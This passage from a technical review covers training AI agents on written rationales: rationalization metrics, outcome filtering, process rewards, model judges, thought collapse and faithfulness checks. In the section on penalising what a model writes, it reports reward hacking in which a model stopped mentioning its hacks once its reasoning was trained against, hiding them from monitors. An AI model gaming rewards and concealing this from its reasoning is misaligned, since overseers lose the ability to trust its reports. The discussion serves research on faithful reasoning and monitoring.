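The advice to check solutions is also harder to follow for agents. A program can test a maze plan before anyone uses it, but an agent acts as it goes, so a check may come too late, for example after the agent has deleted a file. Kambhampati and colleagues treat calls to outside tools separately from the text before them because a call commits the agent to something it may be unable to undo.

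Researchers could easily repeat the swap with an agent's training data by taking Lee and colleagues' trajectories, keeping every action and exchanging the reasoning between unrelated tasks. If the new agent did as well as the one trained on the original reasoning, the benefit would not depend on whether the reasoning matched the task. If it did only as well as the one trained without reasoning, the benefit would depend on that match. If it did worse than that, irrelevant reasoning would be worse than none.

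## How rationales are written and checked

Experts rarely write down a reason for each action, so developers often have a language model add the reasons afterwards. *EvoCUA* (2026) describes such a procedure for agents that operate a computer. At most steps of a recorded trajectory, a general-purpose model receives the task, the earlier steps, the current screen and the action that came next. It writes reasoning for that action, and the history for the next step includes this reasoning.

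A rationale that a model writes for an expert's action is a post-hoc rationalization, though it may be true. If the expert picked up a lettuce during a task that called for one, "I need the lettuce" is a safe guess. But the model has no way to determine why the expert searched the left cupboard first, and it will write a reason for that too.

### Writing a reason with the answer in view

A model that can see the expert's action a samples its rationale z from P(z | o, a), but the trained agent has to write z from the observation o alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this mismatch on chat queries, where a full response takes the place of the action.

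Their simplest measure is word overlap, the share of the response's informative words that turn up in the rationale, not counting words from the query. Another measure tracks the response's influence on each token of the rationale. It is the average of

H(next token | query, text so far) − H(next token | query, response, text so far),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is large if seeing the response makes the writer much surer of what to write next. The last measure, recoverability, is the share of the uncertainty about the response that the rationale removes. If the response costs 2.0 bits per token to predict without the rationale and 1.2 bits with it, the score is 0.8 / 2.0, or 0.4.

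An obvious remedy is to tell the writer not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues instead have it first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", without any values, and then expand the outline into a full rationale. The table shows rescaled scores, where lower means less dependence on the response.

| How the model wrote the rationale | Word overlap | Influence on each token | Recoverability |
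|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap but increased the answer's influence on the text. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. They did not examine the network's internals to test this.

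They then trained models on 100,000 chat queries with each kind of rationale. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before this training and 33.3% after training on ordinary rationalizations. With outlines it scored 40.0%, or 44.2% if a model fine-tuned to write outlines had produced the rationales. Much of the drop may be due to the chat queries, which contained little mathematics this difficult, rather than to rationalization. In a smaller comparison on a chat benchmark, training on a strong model's normal reasoning gave a score of 45.2 and training on ordinary rationalizations gave 44.0, which suggests that using rationalizations instead of normal reasoning lowers chat performance only slightly.

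Another way to test a reason written in hindsight is to see whether it helps solve the problem without the answer. In *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), a model reads a solved problem, proposes several ideas that could have led to the solution, and then tries to solve the problem from each idea. Ideas that lead to a solution are better training targets. The paper warns that the model may learn to ignore the ideas and solve the problem directly, in which case a useless idea would pass the test.

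### Keeping the text that led to success

Developers can also filter rationales by their results. In STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes reasoning and an answer for each problem, trains on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeats. When the model fails on a problem, it gets the right answer and writes reasoning that leads to it, so some of the training text is again rationalization.

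The equivalent for agents is to keep only trajectories that complete the task. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how rough this filter is. Experts labeled every step in 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents as correct, neutral or wrong. Steps that depend on an earlier mistake also count as wrong until the agent corrects it.

| Tasks | Wrong steps in successful attempts | Correct steps in failed attempts |
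|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several searches | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| GAIA, research with web tools | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| BFCL, use of software tools | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 8.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping only successful attempts therefore lets in some bad steps and throws away many good ones.

In ordinary text, it is hard to measure how often a right answer follows invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a set of artificial word problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and how each depends on the others. The program checks that a written solution defines each quantity before using it, computes it from the right inputs, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity in the question.

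In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (sections of intestine). A solver should count the organs in a manatee by adding the glands to the ilea. The program rejects a step that adds the manatees to the ilea, even though the sum is the same.

The researchers trained small transformers only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones.

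| Operations | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid solution |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

A filter that kept every correct answer to the hardest problems would keep nearly one invalid solution for every two valid ones. About half of these invalid solutions have flaws visible without looking at the problem, mostly text that the program cannot parse. Finding the flaws in the other half requires comparing the solution with the problem. The check is strict, since a single wrong input fails a whole solution, and these networks are tiny compared with the models behind current agents. Still, the result suggests that filtering by outcome works worst on hard, unfamiliar tasks, where developers most need new training data.

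The filter can even pass text that nobody could follow. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the opening sentences of every training solution, about a fifth of the text, the trained network solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, compared with 58.0% for a network trained on intact solutions. None of the first network's solutions passed the check. However, a network trained on solutions swapped between problems answered only 82% of ordinary problems correctly, compared with 88% for a network trained on answers alone. In maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, by contrast, small networks gained a great deal from swapped traces.

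A valid solution can also give a false impression of planning. The networks normally computed only the quantities they needed, but in all their training problems, the question was about the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers asked about a different quantity, the share of correct answers that included unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on 20-operation problems. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question.

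### Scoring single steps

Scoring each step separately avoids treating every step of a successful attempt as good. The most direct method is to have people score the steps. In Fan and colleagues' data, two experts labelled each step independently and agreed 89.1% of the time. The reported kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, implies that they would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance. The experts could also see labels suggested by three AI models, which may have made their own labels more alike. A separate group that worked without suggestions matched the final labels on 84% of the steps in 100 trajectories.

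These labels are probably the best available evidence of whether a step helped. They are weaker evidence about the rationale, because an expert can see that opening the fridge was sensible but not whether the agent opened it for the reason it wrote.

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers estimate the value of a step by sampling. *GenPRM* (2025) follows a method from *Math-Shepherd*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. In this method, a model completes the solution several times from the end of the step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer.

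The method rates the position the agent ends up in and does not check what the agent wrote, so a false sentence can score higher than a true one. Suppose a household agent writes "The lettuce is in the fridge" and walks to the fridge. The fridge is empty, but the lettuce is on the counter beside it, and 6 of 8 continuations succeed, so the sentence scores 0.75. In another attempt, the agent writes "The lettuce is not in cupboard 1", which is true, and walks to a cupboard at the far end of the kitchen. It now has few steps left, and only 1 of 8 continuations succeeds, so the sentence scores 0.125.

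Even as ratings of positions, these scores are imprecise. With n continuations and a success rate p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

or about 0.15 for the first step and 0.12 for the second. The 95% confidence intervals run from 35% to 97% and from 0.3% to 53%. The first position is probably better, since a gap this large would appear only about 4% of the time if the two were equally good. But a developer who scores thousands of steps will meet many such accidents. A position with a true success rate of 50% gives six or more successes out of eight about 14% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations, and for an agent each of them means running the rest of the task.

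*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes methods that simplify the score further to a "hard" label, which marks a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. Both steps in the example would count as correct. With eight continuations, even a step from which each continuation has a 10% chance of success would be marked correct 57% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead keeps the count, 6 out of 8, so that training does not treat 0.75 as the exact success rate.

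Taking more samples would not remove the bias introduced by the model that writes the continuations. *SCAN* (2025) points out that the score estimates that model's chance of success, not whether the step is correct. A strong model may recover from a mistake, and a weak one may fail after a correct step. *GenPRM* notes that correct steps on hard problems can get low scores for this reason. The score also depends on everything that happened before the step. If only 1 of 8 continuations succeeded when started just before the agent wrote about cupboard 1, that step did no measurable harm.

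### Reward models on agent steps

A process reward model learns to predict step scores, so it can rate a new step without sampling. Most early examples came from mathematics. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models work for agents that use software tools. Each of its 984 test cases gives the history of a task and two possible next actions, one right and one wrong, so guessing scores 50%.

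Four reward models built for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, no better than guessing. The general models GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% and 75%. A 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained for tool use scored highest, at 78.6%.

That lead comes entirely from one of the four groups of tasks, BFCL, where the specialised model scored 86% and the two general models scored 44% and 46%. The specialised model had trained on other BFCL examples. It was behind both general models on two of the other groups and level with Claude on the third. The BFCL labels may also be unreliable. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with more than half of them during the test, which is odd because they were two of the three models that verified the benchmark's labels. People agreed with 96% of the labels in a random sample of 100 verified cases from the whole benchmark.

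When Li and colleagues used reward models to guide an agent's search among eight options, models with accuracy below 50% often lowered the agent's success rate compared with using no reward model.

### Model judges

General models can also act as judges, labeling every step of a trajectory. Fan and colleagues compared the labels from 20 such models with those from human experts. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking switched on, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps. By a rough calculation from the benchmark's statistics, a judge that called every step correct would score about 63%, and most of the open models scored below that. Gemini correctly identified the first wrong step, or that there was none, in only 65.8% of trajectories. Newer models may do better.

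Both judges that Fan and colleagues examined closely called too many steps correct, and they had the most trouble with neutral steps, such as a reasonable search that finds nothing. If developers use a lenient judge to select training data, plausible-looking mistakes are the most likely to end up in it.

An imperfect judge can still be useful. In one test, Fan and colleagues had judges choose the best of eight attempts at each GAIA task. The best judge's choices were right 56.6% of the time when it rated only the outcome, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. The percentages imply that the test had 53 tasks, so the improvement was four tasks.

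Judging whether a rationale is honest is harder than judging whether a step helped. Peng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to rate how much each rationale seemed to depend on the known answer. Both judges rated the rationales from the fine-tuned outline writer as clearly less dependent. But they rated ordinary rationalizations almost the same as those whose writer had to hide the answer, even though the answer had more influence on the second group by the entropy measure. A judge that only reads the text may miss this kind of dependence.

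### Predicting the action from the rationale

If a rationale explains an action, a reader should be able to work out the action from the rationale. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to test agents that operate phones. A separate model predicts the action implied by the agent's rationale, and the researchers compare both the predicted and actual actions with the correct one.

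| | Agent acted correctly | Agent acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale implies the correct action | Both right | Execution gap |
| Rationale implies a different action | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

Execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps, and a sizable number remained even in the largest agents. For example, an agent might write that it will tap the plus button and then launch an app instead.

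The predicting model also sees the screen and the recent history, because a phrase like "click the confirm button" means little without them. It may find the correct action from the screen even when the rationale is vague or empty. Running it without the rationale would show how often this happens. Dong and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels for a sample of 1,800 steps, but they dropped every case that an annotator found undecidable or on which the two annotators disagreed, so the comparison covers only the clearer cases.

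Agreement between rationale and action is also a poor target by itself. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACT* that an agent can raise it by changing its plan to justify a wrong action, or by carrying out a bad plan exactly. When they trained a phone agent to prefer the correct action whatever its rationale had planned, agreement fell from 83.7% to 80.0%, while success rose by one task out of 116. When they corrected the action only where the plan was already right, and kept the training from penalising that plan, agreement rose to 89.7% and success rose from 60.3% to 69.0%.

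Dong and colleagues rate a rationale more highly if the correct action can be predicted from it, whereas Peng and colleagues treat very high predictability as a sign that the writer copied the answer. For example, an agent that writes "I will take the lettuce" and then takes it passes Dong and colleagues' test perfectly but gives no reason for the action.

### Reasons based on alternatives that someone tried

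A rationale is easier to trust if it rests on evidence about what else could have happened. Zhang and colleagues provide this evidence by running alternatives to the expert's action and giving the results to the agent's own model before it explains the expert's choice. In the shopping example, the model is given the result of clicking on each shirt. It writes a separate explanation for each alternative. The training loss is the usual one for rationales and actions, so the new element is the evidence behind the explanations. The researchers mixed the resulting training examples with the original expert data.

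The researchers trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In a second method, each model learned to predict the result of each action and wrote no explanations. The table shows the range of scores across the three models after plain imitation and how many points each method added.

| Benchmark | Plain imitation | Gain with explanations | Gain with predicted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, trip planning | 16.7–19.4 | 12.8–15.0 | 5.5–8.9 |
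| WebShop, online shopping | 41.8–51.6 | 10.6–10.9 | 4.6–18.4 |
| ScienceWorld, school experiments | 51.6–54.7 | 3.9–13.3 | 2.3–5.5 |
| BFCL, software tools | 16.0–26.7 | 4.0–8.0 | 2.6–4.0 |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 78.1–80.5 | 3.9–7.8 | 4.7–5.5 |
| τ-bench, customer service | 24.3–35.9 | 4.4–5.8 | 1.8–4.9 |
| WebArena-Lite, websites | 4.2–6.1 | 1.2–3.6 | 2.4–3.6 |
| SearchQA, questions that need searching | 38.0–41.0 | 0.6–2.1 | 0.9–3.3 |

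Explanations and predicted results both beat imitation in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Explanations did better than predicted results in 13 of them, worse in 9 and equally well in 2. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model what the alternatives lead to, whether or not that is turned into reasons. Explanations had the clearest advantage in trip planning, where a plan has to satisfy many constraints at once.

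Zhang and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on rationales whose writer had not seen any alternatives or their results.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| Rationales without tried alternatives | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| Explanations based on tried alternatives | 58.2 | 85.2 |

The agent did worse with ungrounded rationales than with no added rationales, by 22 points in WebShop. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to invented facts in the rationales. The mix of training data may also have contributed, because the agent trained on grounded rationales also saw the expert data without added rationales. Ungrounded rationales can sometimes help. In Song and colleagues' data, a model wrote the rationales after being given the correct actions, and they improved performance on new tasks.

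Trying alternative actions before writing a rationale does not remove hindsight. In one ALFWorld example, the agent has just arrived at a desk with three books on it. The writer of the rationale states that examining the desk or the drawers reveals nothing new, but knows this only because the researchers had already run those actions. The trained agent learns to write such statements before it has examined anything. That may be harmless in a game where examining a desk rarely helps, but elsewhere it could teach an agent to assert things it has not checked.

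The method also assumes that the expert's action is better than the alternatives. Two to four alternatives worked best. With many more, some of them also led to success, and the model then had to generate reasons against an action that worked.

### Training on an agent's own retrospective explanations

In all these methods, the agent learns to write a reason and then act. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, removed the action from the training target. Their agent attempts a software task, reads the record of its attempt and any test results, and explains which decision mattered and what it should learn from it. It then trains on that explanation alone. If h is the record and y the explanation, the loss is

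L = −(1/T) Σ log π(y_j | h, y_1 … y_{j−1}),

where the sum runs over all T tokens of the explanations. The agent's actions are part of h, so it reads them but never trains to repeat them. In later attempts it has no access to the explanations, and any benefit has to come through the changed weights.

Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 software problems and compared training on explanations with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On SWE-bench Verified, the original model solved 44.2% of tasks, GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates, and training on explanations reached 49.2% after 20. The two methods differ by six tasks out of 500, too few to show that either is better. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the original model scored 23.9% and GRPO 25.3%. The paper gives two figures for training on explanations, 26.8% and 29.0%. The gain in speed is clearer. On the same hardware, 40 updates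 took 4.3 hours with explanations and 8.3 hours with GRPO.

The explanations appear to affect particular actions. Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label the steps of recorded attempts as correct or incorrect, then checked whether training had made the model more likely to produce each step. It had for 32% of correct steps and 21% of incorrect ones, whereas GRPO had for 44% and 45%. In another test, they asked the model to explain how it could have solved each task more directly. Its later attempts used 12% fewer tokens, although the training did not reward short attempts.

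Light and colleagues also report that the agent learned to solve tasks on which all 64 of its first attempts had failed. It succeeded 1.75% of the time after training on one such task and 3.29% after training on another. This is weak evidence of learning, because an agent with a true success rate of 1% or 2% is quite likely to fail 64 times in a row, and 64 failures cannot rule out rates below about 5%. A third task gives better evidence, since success rose from 2 in 64 attempts (about 3%) to about 12%.

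No one checked these explanations for quality before the model trained on them. An explanation might identify the wrong decision as the cause of a failure and still draw attention to the test that failed. Swapping the explanations between unrelated attempts would test whether their content matters.

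## Rationales under reinforcement learning

An agent that learns by imitation needs example text, which someone has to write and check. In reinforcement learning, the agent writes its own rationales as it attempts a task. The reward usually depends only on the result, not on the rationale's content. In the maze experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues, reinforcement learning made plans more accurate but did not make the traces consistently more valid.

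### How an outcome reward credits the text

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, give the formula that GRPO uses to compare attempts at the same task. If an attempt earns reward r, and the attempts in its group have mean reward m and standard deviation σ, the attempt's advantage is

A = (r − m) / σ.

Training raises the probability of every token in the attempt if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative. Each token has the same weight A, whether it belongs to an action or a rationale.

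Suppose two of eight attempts at the lettuce task succeed and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. Then m is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one has −0.58. If the agent wrongly wrote that cupboard 3 was empty but found the lettuce anyway, the false sentence gets the same +1.73 as the action that picked up the lettuce.

Comparing attempts corrects some of these errors. If the false sentence occurs in one successful attempt and three failed ones, its advantages add up to zero. If it occurs in both successful attempts and two failed ones, the sum is +2.31, and the agent will tend to write it more often. Accidents like this should cancel out over many groups, but regular associations with success will not. An agent that writes "everything is going to plan" whenever a step works will write it more often in successful attempts, so training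 reinforces the phrase even though it contributes nothing.

If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. This happens often on tasks the agent almost always fails.

### Imitation and reward on the same data

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) compared models that imitated synthetic rationales with models trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the same abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some observations. Each problem needs a single answer, so the models were not acting as agents. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in points, on 11 kinds of task absent from training.

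| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating rationales | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | +5.91 | +3.77 |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers and good reasoning | +8.15 | +7.31 |
| GRPO on general reasoning problems, reward for correct answers | −0.80 | −1.73 |

Rewarding correct answers worked much better than imitation on the same problems. But reinforcement learning had no general advantage, since it slightly lowered accuracy on problems of a different kind (last row). Imitation might also have worked better with higher-quality synthetic rationales.

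Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with agents. At each step of an expert's trajectory, they sampled an alternative action from the untrained model. They then showed the model both actions in random order and asked it to reason about which was better. The model earned a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action, whatever its reasoning. This stage, called agentic critical training or ACT, comes before ordinary imitation of the expert and, optionally, reinforcement learning on the task itself. At test time, the agent acts without comparing pairs.

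They compared ACT with their own version of Zhang and colleagues' method, in which the model imitates a written explanation of why the expert's action was better. With Qwen3-8B, ACT followed by imitation scored higher on all four tests, with margins ranging from 1 point on WebShop to 10 points on ScienceWorld. With Olmo-3-7B, imitating explanations lowered success on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 62.6% to 42.6%, while ACT raised it to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues had found that explanations helped on ALFWorld with all three of their models, so the explanations in this comparison may have been worse or poorly suited to Olmo.

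Another set of experiments kept the pairs of actions fixed and changed only how Qwen3-8B learned from them. Every version then went through the same imitation and reinforcement learning.

| First stage | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| Imitating the better action | 94.8 | 92.8 | 37.7 | 30.1 |
| DPO, preferring the better action | 93.6 | 90.1 | 41.4 | 33.6 |
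| Reward for choosing, no reasoning | 94.5 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 28.1 |
| Reward for choosing, with reasoning | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the model reasons before it chooses. Reasoning added about 4 points on WebShop and 6.5 on ScienceWorld. On ALFWorld the differences amount to one or two games. DPO used no written reasoning and still came within 1.4 points of full ACT on both WebShop and ScienceWorld, so much of the benefit may come from contrasting good actions with bad ones. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, seeing the results of alternatives helped nearly as much as explanations. The researchers averaged three test runs but did not repeat the training, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

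ACT made the model's reasoning more useful, even though the reward ignored the content of that reasoning. On 400 new pairs, the original Qwen3-8B chose the expert's action 45.0% of the time with reasoning and 46.3% without it. After ACT, the figures were 86.5% and 80.8%, so reasoning gave an advantage of nearly six points. But accuracy without reasoning also rose by 34.5 points, which is most of the 41.5-point gain with reasoning.

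### Thought collapse

Outcome reward can also ruin an agent's reasoning. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to play 24 points. The agent sees a picture of four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, adding one number or operator at a time. A solution can take more than ten steps. The reward is 10 for a correct formula and −1 for an illegal move or wrong formula.

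During reinforcement learning, the agent's thoughts quickly lost their variety. In different positions, it wrote the same thought, that it should append "10" to the formula, and then did so. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. It also occurred in a larger model, and training for twice as long did not prevent it.

Their training method, PPO, treats the thought and the action as a single choice, with log-probability

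log π = λ · log p(thought) + log p(action | thought).

The factor λ compensates for the thought being much longer than the action. The reward affects the thought only through this sum, and there is no separate penalty for misreading the cards. If the text contains no readable action, the agent makes a random legal move, so training rewards or penalizes the text for a move it did not specify.

To prevent collapse, the researchers had GPT-4o correct each thought, with help from a program that finds formulas equal to 24. They trained the agent to imitate the corrected thoughts while continuing to train it on the reward. As in DAgger, they kept all earlier corrections in the training data.

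| Training | Success | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | −15.3 |
| Reward only | 2.5% | −13.0 |
| Corrected thoughts only | 11.0% | −2.9 |
| Reward and corrected thoughts | 17.5% | −2.2 |

The combination beat GPT-4o with the same program, which succeeded 13.5% of the time. But the corrector had access to solutions, and a corrected thought can name the next move, so the agent may have learned which moves were right, not just how to reason. The runs with corrections also stopped games that had become unwinnable, unlike the reward-only run. When the researchers gradually reduced the weight of the corrections, the agent's reasoning tended to collapse again, so outcome reward could not maintain what the agent had learned.

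Collapse was rare in tasks that take five steps or fewer. In one of these, reward alone raised success from 59.5% to 90.5%. Long tasks do not always cause collapse. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning after imitation raised Qwen3-8B's success on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 85.7% to 94.3%. Wei and colleagues' agent played ALFWorld from images alone and succeeded 6% of the time before reinforcement learning. With reward alone, its success rate never exceeded 4%. An agent that almost never succeeds gets little useful feedback from an outcome reward, which may explain the difference.

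### Scoring the reasoning as well as the result

Developers can also score the reasoning and add that score to the reward. Wei and colleagues tried this, using an AI judge to give each thought a numerical score. The agent's total reward rose somewhat, but its success rate did not. They suggest that a number gives the agent too little information about how to improve, and that models are good at finding ways to raise a score without reasoning better.

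Salimi and colleagues had more success with two narrower scores. Coverage is the share of observed details that the reasoning addresses. Directionality is 1 if the reasoning moves from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works backwards, and 0.5 if it does both. Adding these scores to the reward for correct answers raised average accuracy by a further 2.2 points for one model and 3.5 for the other.

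When the reward covered only correct answers, the DeepSeek model became more accurate, but its directionality fell from 0.21 to 0.16. With the added scores in the reward, directionality rose to 0.60. Low directionality resembles post-hoc rationalization. In one problem, a man gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling. A model trained only on correctness answered that he had wished on a shooting star, and it made up a reflection of the star in the water to fit that answer. The model trained with the added scores answered that he had thrown in a penny.

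An AI judge scored the reasoning in both training and the tests, which weakens these measurements. The accuracy gains do not depend on the judge, but they may have a simpler cause than better reasoning. Salimi and colleagues sampled a group of four attempts per problem. If a model is right 80% of the time, all four attempts get the same correctness reward in 41% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Reasoning scores usually still differ within them, so the model can learn from those problems too.

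### Pinocchio, a critic for driving

Foutter and colleagues compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning and found that its paths often improved without better text. They also grouped the results by how the two versions' texts compared. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the later version's text was better. The earlier version did better only when the texts differed and neither fitted the scene. With one annotator and 200 samples split into several categories, these results are weak evidence about any single category.

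An agent can also state the right action and then fail to take it, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. In Foutter and colleagues' scene with the added cyclist, the Alpamayo-1.5 model wrote that it would yield, but then steered without slowing down. To train against such contradictions, the researchers built a critic called Pinocchio. Their own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then produces a path. Pinocchio checks five pairs:

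- whether the description fits the camera image
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path fits the justification

Each check R gives 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for an inconsistent one. The overall score is the product

F = R₁ · R₂ · R₃ · R₄ · R₅,

so one contradiction makes it zero.

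A score of 1 does not prove faithfulness, because the five checks only detect contradictions. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, a planner whose path does not depend on its text can still pass all five, because the text and the path will both involve a lane change.

Foutter and colleagues prove that the score must be 1 if each stage depends only on the one before it and correctly carries over its meaning. The second condition matters because a low score can come from poor perception as well as from an unfaithful rationale. For example, the household agent that wrote that the lettuce must be in the fridge went there because of that sentence, but it would fail the check against the image because the lettuce was on the table.

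To train the critic, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label pairs as consistent or inconsistent. On 100 texts that four people also labelled, Gemini matched the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on Gemini's labels, reached 87% balanced accuracy on new examples. During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward combined the accuracy of its path with

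log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅,

where c is the probability Pinocchio gives that a pair is consistent. One clear contradiction therefore costs the planner much more than several small doubts.

The planners were trained on American roads, and the table shows their results on about 20,000 German driving scenes. Gemini judged consistency. Lower path error is better.

| Training | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Description fits image | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits justification |
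|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Reward for path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reward for path and for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Reward for path and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Rewarding only the path made it match the stated manoeuvre more often, even though the reward did not measure agreement. The descriptions hardly improved. Most of the gain in consistency probably came from better driving, which brought the path closer to a stated manoeuvre that was often already right.

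Pinocchio's score raised overall consistency by another 18 points and made the path error about 4% larger. This comparison favours Pinocchio because Gemini both supplied the critic's training labels and judged the results. Another method, which rewarded text that helped predict the correct path, left overall consistency at 25.0%, slightly lower than before reinforcement learning.

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. They used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes, then checked whether the text and the path both responded properly and whether the path's response followed from the text. The Pinocchio-trained planner met all three conditions in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo-1.5 in three (4.6%). The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of two scenes could easily be due to chance.

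The separate results also suggest that the text and the path are only loosely connected. The Pinocchio-trained planner's text responded to the hazard in 12 scenes and its path in 21. If the two were unrelated, both would respond in about four scenes, close to the five observed.

### Penalising what a model writes

If a reward depends on the text, a model can earn more of it by changing only the text. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed reward hacks in a small run separate from its production models. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended, such as making a program print the expected test results.

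During training, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, while the use of hacking-related words fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model produced 100 hacks at the start and, taking the 26% as a rough guide, 126 in the same number of attempts at the end. Its reasoning would have mentioned 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a small improvement, even though unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46.

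The advantage formula shows how this can happen if the reward penalises the text. Suppose an honest failure gets a reward of 0, a hack gets 1, and mentioning the hack subtracts 0.5. A hack that the model mentions still gets more than an honest failure, so training reinforces it. A hack it doesn't mention gets the full 1, so training also reinforces leaving out the explanation. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning hidden, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that training on the reasoning caused the decline, but it comes from comparing only two runs.

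Developers can also train on reasoning by accident. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's attempts, mostly near the end of training. The effect depends on whether the reward function responds to anything in the reasoning.

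Rewards for good reasoning carry a similar risk. Salimi and colleagues chose coverage and directionality partly because other scores are easier for a model to raise by writing at length or hedging. Pinocchio's score can rise because the planner changes its path to fit its justification, or because it changes its justification to fit a path it would have taken anyway. Only the first change makes the justification a better guide to what determines the car's path.

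## Editing the rationale to see whether the action changes

Researchers can test whether a driving planner's rationale influences its path by holding the scene fixed, editing the rationale and checking whether the path changes. In the earlier notation, they compare π(a | z, o) with π(a | z′, o), where z′ is the edited rationale.

### What an edit can show

Suppose a household agent writes "The lettuce is in the fridge, so I will open the fridge". A researcher changes the first "fridge" to "cupboard 2", and the agent opens the fridge anyway. The agent may have ignored the rationale, but it may also have followed the second half of the sentence, which still names the fridge, or relied on an observation that contradicts the edit. If it can keep writing after the edit, it may correct the error in its next sentence and act on the correction.

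A changed action is easier to interpret. If the agent opens cupboard 2 after the edit, this shows that its text can change its action in this situation. But the original sentence may still not have been its reason for opening the fridge. An agent that had chosen the fridge before writing anything might still follow text that named another place.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four kinds of edit on a 175-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions:

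- **Truncation:** they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- **Inserted mistakes:** another model put an error into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.
- **Filler:** they replaced the reasoning with dots.
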